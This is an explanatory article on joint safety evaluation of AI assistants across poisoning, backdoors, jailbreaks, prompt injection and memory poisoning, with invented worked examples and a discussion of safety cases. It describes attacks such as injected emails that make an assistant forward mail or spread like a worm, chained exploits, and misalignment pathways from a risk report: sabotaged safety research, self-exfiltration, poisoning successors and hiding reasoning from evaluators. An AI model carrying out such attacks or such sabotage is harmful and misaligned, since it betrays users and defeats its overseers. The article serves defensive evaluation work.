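# Joint safety evaluation of AI systems across red teaming, data poisoning and prompt injection

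## Kinds of attack and how each is tested

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies build these models into chatbots, search tools and agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user by operating other software. People can attack these systems through the user's prompt, through material the model processes while working, such as a web page or an email, or through the model's training data and weights (also called parameters), the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave before a real attacker does.

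An attack class is a family of attacks that share a point of entry and a kind of attacker. Each point of entry has its own research literature and its own tests. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, what they can reach and how much effort they can spend. In a joint assessment, testers try several attack classes on one system, including combinations of them, and interpret the results together. The main alternative is to test each class separately and reason from the results.

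*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as report AI 100-2, contains a taxonomy that is the natural starting point for definitions. It classifies attacks by the kind of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

### An email assistant from training to use

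Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads a customer's inbox, summarises messages, and drafts and sends replies. A different developer trained the underlying model, first on text scraped from the web (pre-training), then on smaller sets of example answers and human ratings that taught it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests (fine-tuning). The company added a system prompt, a standing set of instructions placed ahead of everything else the model reads. It also connected the model to the mail server and gave it a memory, a store of notes it keeps between tasks.

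Data poisoning happens earliest in a model's development. An attacker plants material in the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Web-scale scraping makes this feasible. Dataset publishers often distribute a list of web addresses rather than the text itself, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Fine-tuning data is exposed too, because developers may gather it from many people. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks in which poisoning 0.001% of tokens (word fragments) was enough to degrade a model's medical answers.

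Attackers often use poisoning to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The email assistant might serve every customer well until a message containing the trigger arrives, and then ignore its safeguards. The attacker therefore needs two kinds of access, one to plant the backdoor and one to trigger it. The second is a real obstacle for most systems but very easy to get for an email assistant, since anybody can send it an email.

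Model poisoning achieves the same result by altering the weights directly. Our company took its model from somebody else, and a malicious supplier could have built the backdoor in. Companies also often store weights at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantisation. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers can exploit common quantisation methods so that a full-precision model that looks benign becomes harmful when compressed. Testers should therefore examine the compressed version that customers will use.

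Once the assistant is running, a customer may attack it with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer has trained or told it to refuse, such as writing phishing messages. The customer only needs to be able to send prompts. Some jailbreaks exploit a tension between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request in a form that the model understands but its safety training didn't cover. People write jailbreaks by hand, or generate and refine them with search algorithms or a second language model.

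In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads, and the instruction makes the model act against its user's interests. This works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old way of sneaking commands into databases. In one of their examples, an injected instruction makes the model forward certain emails to the attacker. In another, a malicious email makes the model send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack spreads like a computer worm.

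The last opening is the assistant's memory. Memory poisoning plants false or malicious entries in the notes an agent keeps between tasks. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security group Forcepoint X-Labs in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact", which the agent retrieves and trusts weeks later in unrelated tasks. For the email assistant, the entry might be a false note that a supplier has changed its bank account. The note causes no harm until the customer asks for help with an invoice, and by then the original email may be gone.

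| Attack class | Attacker | Access needed | Harm sought | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Anyone whose text a developer may collect for training | Part of the training data | A backdoor, or bad answers to chosen queries | Train a model on data with a known dose of poison; compare its behaviour with and without the trigger |
| Model poisoning (altered weights) | A malicious supplier, or someone who tampers with the model | The model's weights | A backdoor, or bad answers to chosen queries | Search the weights and the model's behaviour for signs of a backdoor |
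| Jailbreak | The user | Ability to send prompts | Output or actions that the developer forbids | Benchmarks of forbidden requests, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench; expert red teaming |
| Prompt injection | A third party, such as the sender of an email | Something the assistant will read | Leaked mail, actions the user never asked for, a disabled service | Simulated tasks in which a tool returns hostile text, as in AgentDojo |
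| Memory poisoning | A third party, or another user where memory is shared | A route into the stored notes, often an injected instruction | Wrong or malicious behaviour in later tasks | Plant an entry in one session; check what the agent does in a later one |

The tests in the last column vary widely in cost and in who can run them. Anyone with an account can try a jailbreak, and anyone with a test inbox can try an injection. A controlled poisoning experiment requires training a model, so the email company cannot run one on a model it receives already trained. It also cannot easily inspect the training data, since few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details of their sources. The company will usually know much more about how its assistant handles hostile emails than about whether somebody poisoned the model two years earlier.

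### Where the NIST categories differ from everyday usage

"Prompt injection" is the most confusing term. In everyday usage it mostly means hostile text in an email or web page. Vassilev and colleagues use it for any attack that exploits the combination of untrusted input with a prompt written by a more trusted party. By their definition, a user who types instructions to override the system prompt is carrying out direct prompt injection, and hostile text in an email is indirect prompt injection. Their glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the user, but they also list jailbreaking among the techniques an outsider can use in an indirect injection. The everyday usage is more convenient for planning tests because it separates attacks by the user from attacks that harm the user.

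The taxonomy, by contrast, defines "poisoning" more narrowly than common speech does. Its glossary limits the term to attacks during training. The taxonomy classes "knowledge base poisoning", in which an attacker plants a document in a database that the model consults while answering, as indirect prompt injection. Memory poisoning has no entry, but OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, treats it as a separate class. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* (2026), an explainer from a software vendor, gives the reasons: the planted content survives from one session to the next, and weeks can pass before it has an effect.

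Terms for hidden behaviours are also inconsistent. Most people use "backdoor" and "trojan" interchangeably. In the NIST glossary, "trojan" means a malicious modification to the model, but it can also mean the "backdoor pattern", which is the trigger.

A larger difference is that the taxonomy groups attacks first by the property that the attacker violates: availability (the system stops working for its users), integrity (it works towards the attacker's ends), privacy, or the developer's restrictions on misuse. Prompt injection appears under all four. A company that reports good results "on privacy" is therefore combining several classes of attack, and may be giving little information about any of them.

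These categories may soon change. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor that focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. Comments are open until 18 December.

### Success rates, judges and adaptive attacks

Most of these tests end in an attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved:

attack success rate = goals achieved ÷ goals attempted

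The judge is the person, program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence being tested.

In an invented example, testers choose 50 attack goals for an email assistant, each a specific message that it should never forward to an outside address. They write one injected email per goal, and a program checks the outgoing mail to determine whether each attack succeeded. The assistant forwards 20 of the 50 messages, so the attack success rate is 40%.

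The company now adds a filter that scans incoming mail for hidden instructions. When the testers send the same 50 emails again, only 2 succeed (4%). They then study the filter and rewrite the emails to get past it, and 15 succeed (30%). Both rates are correct, but the 4% applies only to attackers who don't know about the filter, and a real attacker may well know about it.

Suppose instead that the judge is a language model that sees only the assistant's replies to the customer. In 5 of the 15 successful attacks, the assistant forwards the message without mentioning it. The judge misses those 5 and reports 10 successes, or 20%, although the assistant's behaviour has not changed.

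Vassilev and colleagues want researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves. They observe that new defences often look powerful but fail quickly against unforeseen attacks. They also use "adaptive" in a second sense, for a jailbreak that unfolds over several turns and adjusts to the model's replies, which it can do without being tuned to any defence. Even within one test, a success rate means little unless the reader knows the judge and the threat model, and comparing rates across studies raises further problems.

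### Why poisoning is also an alignment problem

Alignment is the effort to make a model do what its developers and users intend. Jailbreaks and injections use hostile inputs to bypass the training meant to make the model behave well. With poisoning, the attacker influences the training itself. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test of its behaviour and still do what the attacker intends when the trigger appears.

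Ordinary tests miss backdoors because they are unlikely to include the trigger. According to the NIST glossary, a trojan's trigger has to be rare in normal use, or it would disturb the model's performance and arouse suspicion. If the trigger appears by chance in one email in ten million, and the company tests its assistant on 10,000 ordinary emails, the probability that at least one contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000, or about 0.1%. A clean result on that test is therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor. Testing ten times as many emails would raise the probability to about 1%.

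Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived fine-tuning by the model's new owners, and other research in which they survived additional safety training. Finding one trigger does not rule out others, since several can coexist without interfering with one another, according to work that Chen and colleagues review. A theoretical construction exists for trojans that no test could detect, although nobody has shown it to be practical.

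Some researchers look for backdoors inside the network by trying to identify what its internal features represent. A company can also treat the model as untrusted and limit the damage it can do. For example, requiring the customer's approval before the email assistant sends anything to a new address helps against a triggered backdoor, an injected email and a poisoned memory. It does little to stop a customer who wants help writing phishing messages.

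### Test together or argue from separate evidence

The email company will probably have separate success rates for jailbreaks and injections, perhaps a memory test, and some assurance from its supplier about the training data. Research on defences is also divided by attack type. In *Safety at Scale*, a survey of 706 papers, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2025) put all these attacks into one taxonomy but review the defences against each type separately. They call for more comprehensive safety evaluations.

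There are two views of what the company should do. It could attack the same assistant through several entry points in one exercise, including combinations such as an injected email that carries a backdoor's trigger. The cost is that testers have less time for each attack, and a thin test of everything may miss what a determined attacker would find. Or the company could keep the separate tests and join them in a safety argument, also called a safety case, which is a structured written case that the system's risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. The views differ on whether the company can predict from separate results, however good, how its assistant will fare against an attacker who can combine attacks.

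## The case for testing several kinds of attack together

One reason to test several kinds of attack together is that an attacker with several options will pick the most weakly defended one, and may use one attack to prepare for another. A defence against one kind of attack may also change the assistant's exposure to a different kind. Tests that only send messages to a finished model cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger the testers do not know. Some of these points follow from logic and hold for any system, but others depend on how real attackers and models behave and need evidence.

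### Attackers choose the weakest route

Suppose an attacker has three ways to get copies of a customer's invoices. In this invented example, an email with a hidden instruction works 2% of the time, a false note in the assistant's memory works 5% of the time, and a backdoor in the model works 30% of the time. An attacker who knows these rates and can use any of the three will choose the backdoor, so the customer faces a 30% risk. Cutting the injection rate from 2% to 1% would not lower that risk. If the company has tested only injection and memory, the highest rate it knows of is 5%. If it has tested all three and publishes the average, it reports about 12%.

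Which routes real attackers know about and have the resources to use is an empirical question, and Microsoft's AI red team has some evidence on it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) reports that hand-written prompts and other basic techniques often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, and sometimes better. Criminals seem to prefer simple methods too. The paper cites an analysis of 100 web pages that had apparently evaded an automated phishing detector, whose creators relied on tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos.

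In one of the team's own operations, the weak point was a video-processing service outside the model, which a tester who attacked only the model would have missed. The service used an outdated software component, and an attacker could have reached internal resources by uploading a malicious file.

Poisoning looks harder by comparison, but it may take less effort than researchers had assumed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, studied it with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* describes how they planted the same backdoor in models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, whereas earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors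 that trigger low-stakes behaviour. A real attacker would also have to wait for a developer to collect the documents and train on them, and would have little control over which companies then used the model.

The weakest-route argument supports testing every attack class, but it doesn't require testing them together. Separate teams could each test one class, and the company could plan around the worst result.

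### One attack can prepare the way for another

Chained attacks are harder to cover with separate tests. In an example with invented numbers, an attacker emails the assistant a hidden instruction. A filter stops half of these instructions, and the model obeys 4% of those that reach it, so 0.5 × 0.04 = 2% of attempts succeed.

Suppose the same attacker had earlier poisoned the model's training data so that the model obeys 60% of hidden instructions that come with a certain trigger. If the attacker puts the trigger in the email, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of attempts succeed.

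| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction without the trigger | 2% | 2% |
| Hidden instruction with the trigger | 2% | 30% |

The company's injection test gives 2% whether or not the model is poisoned, because the testers don't know that a trigger exists and so use emails without it. A poisoning test, in which researchers plant the backdoor themselves and type the trigger into a prompt, might give the 60%, but those prompts never pass through the mail filter. Neither test gives the 30%. An analyst could calculate it by multiplying 50% by 60%, but would need to know that the poisoned model treats instructions in emails like typed ones and that the filter stops triggered emails no more often than others.

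The example depends on the trigger being secret. If the poisoning had made the model more obedient to every hidden instruction, an ordinary injection test of the deployed model would show the 30% figure straight away. The company would know it had a problem, though not the cause.

The gap between 2% and 30% widens when the attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends ten emails has a 1 − 0.98^10 = 18% chance of at least one success against the clean model and a 1 − 0.7^10 = 97% chance against the poisoned model.

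How much the company should worry also depends on how likely the poisoning is. If q is the probability that the attacker has managed to poison the model, a single email with the trigger succeeds with probability

q × 30% + (1 − q) × 2%

This comes to 2.3% when q is 1%, barely above the figure for a clean model, and 4.8% when q is 10%. These averages don't show how serious poisoning can be when many companies build on the same model, because a successful attack on the training data exposes all of them at once.

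By the rules of probability, the chance that a two-stage attack succeeds is the chance that the first stage works times the chance that the second works given that the first has. A separate test measures the second stage's chance of working without the first, and only experiments can show how much that differs from its chance after the first has worked.

The clearest real case involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates websites and software for its user. In 2025, a team at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two conventional security flaws in it. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team at first thought that the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, a form of prompt injection, and the full chain worked about half the time. In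 some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

Tested separately, the software flaws would have scored at or near zero, so the combined test revealed a risk that a separate one would have missed. However, this is one success on one product, and OpenAI doesn't give a success rate for the hijacking alone, so readers can't work out how much the combination added.

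Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a three-stage Microsoft operation. The testers first used injected prompts to identify a product's internal functions. They then used a hidden instruction to make the product write a script that ran those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data.

Every stage of both chains took place while the system was running. The chains are good evidence for testing attacks in combination, but they are no evidence that poisoning would raise a model's obedience, whether from 4% to 60% or by any other amount.

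### A defence against one attack can affect another

Jailbreaks, injections and backdoors all act through the same weights, and often through the same filters and system prompt, so a change made to stop one can affect the others. Whether a particular defence makes other attacks easier has to be tested, and experiments on image classifiers have found some defences that do.

For example, the company behind the email assistant might collect hostile emails that customers report and fine-tune the model to ignore the instructions in them. This may make injections less effective, but it also lets anyone who can report an email put text into the training data.

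Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed a related tension in Microsoft's Phi-3 models. The larger models generally followed users' instructions better, which makes a model more helpful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. The team also warns that repairs can introduce new risks, so it prefers repeated rounds of attack and repair to a single round. It bases this advice on experience and gives no measured example.

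The company can look for such side effects without combined attacks by rerunning all its separate tests on the same version of the assistant whenever it changes a defence. If its jailbreak results come from the March version and its injection results from the June version, it could easily miss a trade-off between resistance to the two kinds of attack.

### Testing inputs cannot rule out an unknown trigger

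Ordinary emails are very unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, and a deliberate search through possible triggers is unlikely to find it either. Suppose the trigger is three particular words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion (50,000³) such sequences, so a tester who tried a thousand every second would need about 4,000 years to try them all, and the trigger might be longer than three words. However many inputs the tester tries, and however well chosen they are, a model could behave well on all of them and badly on one left untested.

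In image recognition, real backdoors can stay this well hidden. Armory's *Poisoning*, part of the documentation for a platform that tests attacks and defences, lists four main measurements for a model trained on poisoned data: accuracy on clean images across all categories, accuracy on clean images in the category under attack, overall accuracy when the attacked category carries the trigger, and the attack success rate. In a well-executed attack all four are high, so a buyer who checked only accuracy would see a model that works well.

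A red team that tries jailbreaks, injections and false memories on a finished model is about as unlikely to hit a backdoor's trigger as a team that tries only jailbreaks. Assessing backdoors therefore requires other evidence, such as records of where the training data came from or a search of the weights for signs of tampering. TrojAI, a US government research programme, focused on searching for backdoors. Researchers can also plant a backdoor and study how it behaves, as UK AISI and its partners did.

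### How existing programmes have combined attack classes

The simplest way to combine attack classes is to put them in one research plan. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from early 2025, groups data poisoning, prompt injection and tampering with a model's weights as "3rd party attacks". All three can let an outsider control the actions or goals of an otherwise benign system. The institute treats misuse by a system's own users, including jailbreaks, as a separate problem. UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists misuse of models whose weights are public as a further category.

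This grouping fits the hypothetical attack chain well, because the same outsider could poison the data and later send the email. It fits less well when the attacker is also the user. Someone who planted a backdoor and then typed the trigger to get forbidden answers would be committing both a third-party attack and misuse.

The agenda includes plans for better evaluations of defences against poisoning and injection, and for stronger attacks to test those defences. The institute has since published work on individual kinds of attack. Its 250-document study covered only poisoning. UK AISI's list of Red Team posts up to 23 November 2026 includes that study and a separate post on an automated jailbreak method from February 2026. Judging by their titles, none of the listed posts describes a test that combines the two.

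UK AISI has also done joint testing, but of defences. From May 2025 it attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, testing both the complete product and versions with some protections switched off so that it could examine the others. OpenAI says the work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some concerned product configurations that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI found testing the whole product especially useful. All the attacks were attempts to get forbidden output, though, so the exercise tested many layers of defence against only one class of attack.

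GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) went further by giving researchers on different attacks the same tools and scoring. It was a programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and dealt mainly with systems that recognise images, sounds and video. It covered poisoning and evasion. In evasion, an attacker alters what a running system perceives, for instance by putting stickers on a street sign. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), asked for defences against broad categories of attack and excluded research that dealt only with specific ones. Each team working on defences could still choose poisoning, evasion or both.

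Every defence received a score based on accuracy. Let N be a system's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack, and M its accuracy under attack with the new defence in place. Then

defence score = (M − P) ÷ (N − P)

The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the defence restores. If an attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 10%, and the defence raises it to 66%, the score is 56 ÷ 80 = 0.7. DARPA wanted teams to exceed 0.7 in the programme's second phase. A team working on poisoning and a team working on evasion could report their results in the same unit, but their separate scores do not measure how a system performs when it faces both attacks.

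DARPA (2021) released the GARD programme's tools to the public. The main one, Armory, runs attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, using a library of code for several classes of attack, including evasion and poisoning. DARPA also released a set of defences with known flaws so that researchers could practise finding faults. It had noticed that developers often expected a defence to work against a range of attacks, but it then failed against minor variations. By March 2024, DARPA had passed defensive tools from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (DefenseScoop, 2024).

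DARPA had planned to test combinations of attacks. In its call for proposals, it noted that nobody had yet introduced parallel attacks of this kind, but it considered them realistic enough to explore later in the programme. It asked for a testbed that could run published attacks "and their combinations", with support due in the second phase.

The public scenarios are more modest. In Armory's *Scenarios*, which describes the platform's tests as of late 2022, every scenario involves either evasion or poisoning. One evasion test attacks a system's colour and depth images together, so GARD did combine attacks on different kinds of sensor data. The backdoor tests also have two stages, in which the attacker first poisons the training data and later shows the model the trigger. But no scenario runs an ordinary evasion attack on a poisoned model, which would show whether the poisoning had made evasion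 easier.

Microsoft's red team has gone furthest in chaining attacks. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe each operation by the system, the person whose behaviour the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness these exploit, and the impact. In their example, a scammer sends an email containing a prompt injection that makes an assistant show its user a link that could steal data or install malware.

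A single operation can include several techniques and weaknesses, so a chained attack fits this scheme without special treatment. The scheme covers both security problems, such as stolen data, and safety problems, such as harmful advice, and it includes users who mean no harm as well as attackers. It covers training data less thoroughly. The five case studies are a jailbreak through an image, an automated phone scam, a chatbot's replies to a user in distress, gender bias in generated pictures, and the outdated video component, and none of them involves poisoning.

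The team chooses what to test by starting from a possible harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. For the email company, the harm might be that a customer's invoices reach a stranger. The testers would then list the attacks that could cause this, including those with more than one stage, and skip combinations that couldn't. They could also skip attacks that only work on a more capable model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a small model may be unable to read a malicious instruction written in code, so there is little point in testing it for that.

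However, they describe operations and lessons without giving success rates or a comparison with separate tests. Their evidence shows that chains can work in commercial products, but not how many of the 80 operations included them.

More testers may soon follow a common procedure. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October, divides the work into eight phases, from planning and reconnaissance through exploitation and persistence to reporting and repair. It covers models, applications, agents and multimodal interfaces. This order suits chained attacks, although a team could also complete all eight phases using only one class of attack.

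### A shared agenda is not a joint assessment

A sceptic could object that much of this isn't joint assessment. The email company learns nothing new about its assistant when a government institute lists poisoning and injection under one heading, or when a software library contains both attacks, because nobody has attacked the assistant in either case.

DARPA's later work supports the objection. In 2025 the agency announced SABER, a programme to build a red team for military systems that use AI. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that "what we haven't fully explored is how an adversary can combine these things". Six years earlier, the agency had asked GARD's teams for a testbed that could combine attacks.

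SABER's testers are meant to use physical attacks, attacks on AI models, hacking and electronic warfare against autonomous ground and air vehicles. In a presentation to bidders, DARPA (2025) hypothesised that a red team with these techniques will assess such systems more effectively than one without them. A fair trial of that hypothesis would provide valuable evidence about joint assessment in general. The results would apply only loosely to the email assistant, because language models are outside the programme's scope (DARPA, 2025).

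The objection is right about UK AISI's agenda and GARD's public scenarios. They made joint testing easier by giving people who study different attacks a common vocabulary or common equipment, which is a smaller achievement than doing the testing. The objection is wrong about Microsoft and CAISI, whose testers attacked a single product with several methods in sequence. Agent Security Bench is also more than an agenda, because it runs several classes of attack against the same kinds of agent. But none of the attack chains that Microsoft and CAISI describe began with poisoned training data, and those are the chains that separate tests are least able to reveal.

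To test that combination and replace the table's invented numbers with real ones, testers would need two copies of the model, one trained on clean data and one on data containing a known amount of poisoned data. They would send both copies the same hostile emails, with and without the trigger, through the same mail filter. The email company could make the poisoned copy only by fine-tuning a copy of its model on poisoned examples. The developer can run the full experiment, although a backdoor the developer plants may behave differently from one an attacker designs.

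The number of combinations soon becomes a problem. Five attack classes form ten pairs, and 32 combinations if each class can be present or absent, including no attack at all. Testers with 320 days of expert time could spend 64 days on each class, or 10 days on each combination. Working backwards from a harm to the attacks that could cause it would rule out many of the 32. For the rest, ten days may be too short for a skilled attacker to learn the defences and adapt to them.

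## The case for a written safety argument

The email company does not have to test every combination of attacks if it can show that some combinations hardly matter. For instance, if the customer must approve any message to a new address, an attack that sends one needs that approval whether it uses a backdoor, a hidden instruction, a false memory or all three. People who favour a safety argument want the company to write such reasoning down, so that each test result supports a particular claim and the results don't need to share a unit or add up to a score.

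According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other fields, including health care and high-rise building, have since adopted them. The definition it quotes requires a safety case to argue that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The email company therefore has to argue that its own assistant is safe with its own filter and customers, and can't just pass on its supplier's argument about the model.

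### From test results to a conclusion

A claim is a statement the argument is meant to establish, and evidence is anything that makes the claim more likely to be true. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes red-team results and user studies as empirical evidence, and treats expert judgement and explanations of a model's inner workings as separate kinds. An assumption is a statement the argument relies on without showing that it is true. A gap is a place where a claim needs evidence that nobody has.

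Suppose the company wants to show that an outsider is unlikely to get a customer's invoices through the assistant. The numbers in this example are invented. In an adaptive test, the assistant tries to send an invoice to a new address in response to 15 of 50 hidden instructions (30%) and 10 of 50 false memories (20%). In a separate trial, customers approve 2 of 50 requests to send such a message (4%).

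| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions rarely get an invoice out | Injection test (30%) and approval trial (4%) | Customers stay as careful as they were in the trial | No test of theft by someone whose address the customer already uses |
| False memories rarely get an invoice out | Memory test (20%) and approval trial (4%) | The same | No test of entries older than a month |
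| A backdoor rarely gets an invoice out | The supplier's statement about its training data, and the approval trial (4%) | Customers refuse a backdoored assistant's requests just as often | No test of a backdoored copy |
| No other route matters | A list of routes drawn up by the company's staff | The staff thought of every important route | No outsider has looked for more |

A hidden instruction succeeds 0.3 × 0.04 = 1.2% of the time, and a false memory 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8%. The company has no rate for a backdoor, but it can set an upper limit. Even if a backdoored model obeys every email that contains the trigger, customers approve only 4% of the requests, so at most 4% of those emails succeed. The company can set this limit without knowing whether a trigger exists.

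However, all three figures depend on one trial. If busy customers approve half of the requests they see, the figures rise to 15%, 10% and up to 50%. A reader who saw only the separate attack success rates would not know that the three protections could fail together.

The table is about the theft of customers' invoices, so it leaves out the company's jailbreak results, which involve customers seeking harmful help, such as with phishing. Those results belong under a different claim about misuse, and the company can decide separately how much misuse is acceptable.

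### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

Anthropic has written arguments of this kind about its own models since 2025. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of a model's own actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is a much longer successor, at 186 pages. The report, published on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July and raises Anthropic's rating of this kind of risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

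The section on misalignment concerns a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. It deals mainly with Mythos 5 and Model 2, a slightly more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including deliberately poor work on safety research, a model copying itself to outside computers, and interference in the decisions of major governments.

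Anthropic defines risk as expected catastrophic harm and divides it into parts:

total risk = covered risk + risk through other pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Covered risk comes from unintended misalignment that causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Misalignment is engineered if a person or an AI system produced it on purpose, for example by data poisoning.

Covered risk has three parts of its own: misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists, unknown misalignment that is pervasive, and unknown misalignment that is context-dependent. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs. Context-dependent misalignment appears in circumstances so narrow that training and testing could miss it. For each part,

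risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm that Anthropic fails to prevent

Anthropic then makes eight claims, most of which say that one of these quantities is small.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Tests in which models were bad at hiding their reasoning and actions |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | The cases seen so far look like attempts to do well at a task |
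| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, the training methods, and alignment tests |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Similar evidence, held with less confidence, and the limited abilities of current models |
| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | A harmful plan would probably take several attempts, and Anthropic expects to catch at least one |
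| 6. Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kind in claim 3 | Little direct support; Anthropic relies more on claim 3 |
| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | The eight pathways are the ones Anthropic could think of, and it has an argument about each |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A capable backdoor is hard to insert unnoticed, and few people would want a catastrophe |

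Data poisoning appears twice in this argument. Claim 8 covers it as one way to engineer misalignment. It is also one of the eight pathways, because a misaligned model could poison its successors' training data. In another pathway, the model plants backdoors in code to help a future misaligned model.

Jailbreaks and prompt injection do not appear in any of the eight claims. The report's section on chemical and biological weapons covers users who seek forbidden help and the classifiers Anthropic uses to block it. Treating this kind of misuse separately makes sense, because evidence that a filter stops a would-be bioterrorist has little to do with whether a model has goals of its own.

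### The claim about engineered misalignment

A planted backdoor is context-dependent, but it falls outside claim 4, which covers only misalignment that arises unintentionally. Anthropic's case about poisoned models therefore rests on claim 8, which takes up less than a page, compared with about twelve for claim 3. Anthropic argues that its training methods would make it difficult to insert a capable backdoor that escapes detection, and that few people would deliberately engineer misalignment to cause a catastrophe because people generally act in their own interest.

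UK AISI's 250-document backdoor doesn't refute the first reason, since it was simple and low-stakes. A backdoor that made a model carry out a long, secret plan would presumably be much harder to create. Even so, Anthropic's confidence is hard to reconcile with its earlier statements. In a February 2026 report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by NDTV, Anthropic described backdoors from intentional data poisoning as especially difficult to catch. A newer paper, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), found that adding clean data to poisoned data that had little effect by itself could create a backdoor in small models. Defenders who check each dataset separately may therefore miss the danger.

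The second reason is weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary in his newsletter, that somebody could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse than they intended.

The argument about motive also doesn't help the email company. Plenty of people would like to steal invoices, and a crude backdoor might be enough for them. Anthropic could be right that engineered misalignment carries a low risk of catastrophe even if one of its models contained such a backdoor. The email company would need its own claim about theft, with its own evidence.

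### The claim that threat modelling is sufficient

Claim 7 has to cover every harmful pathway that isn't on Anthropic's list. The support for it is that Anthropic thought carefully about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, identified eight pathways, and has reasons to believe that each is unlikely or that Anthropic would catch the problem in time.

Mowshowitz considers the list useful but insufficient for this purpose. Anthropic chose these eight pathways and thought about how to handle each one, so its success with them is much weaker evidence about how it would handle a surprise. If someone had picked eight pathways that Anthropic had never prepared for, and its protections had worked against all of them, that would be good evidence about a ninth.

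Mowshowitz also objects that the threat model covers only intentional harm. He cites events at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and argues that most of the damage was incidental to what the models were trying to do. If he is right, even a complete list of the ways a model might deliberately cause harm could leave out an important source of risk.

The email company could check its own version of this claim fairly cheaply by asking outside testers, who haven't seen its list of routes, to steal an invoice. If they found a route that wasn't on the list, perhaps one that combined two attacks, the claim would be false. If they found no unlisted route after a serious effort, the company would have better evidence for the claim than its staff's inability to think of another route.

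### How doubt about one claim affects the others

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other seven claims would fail if claim 1, which concerns covert capabilities, were false. It defines covert capabilities as a model's ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain it. Much of the rest of the argument has the form "we would probably have seen this kind of misalignment, and we haven't", which depends on the assumption that a model couldn't hide the misalignment.

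The wording of claim 3 shows how this can go wrong. Anthropic claims that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and supports this with four sub-claims, two that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether the four together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are.

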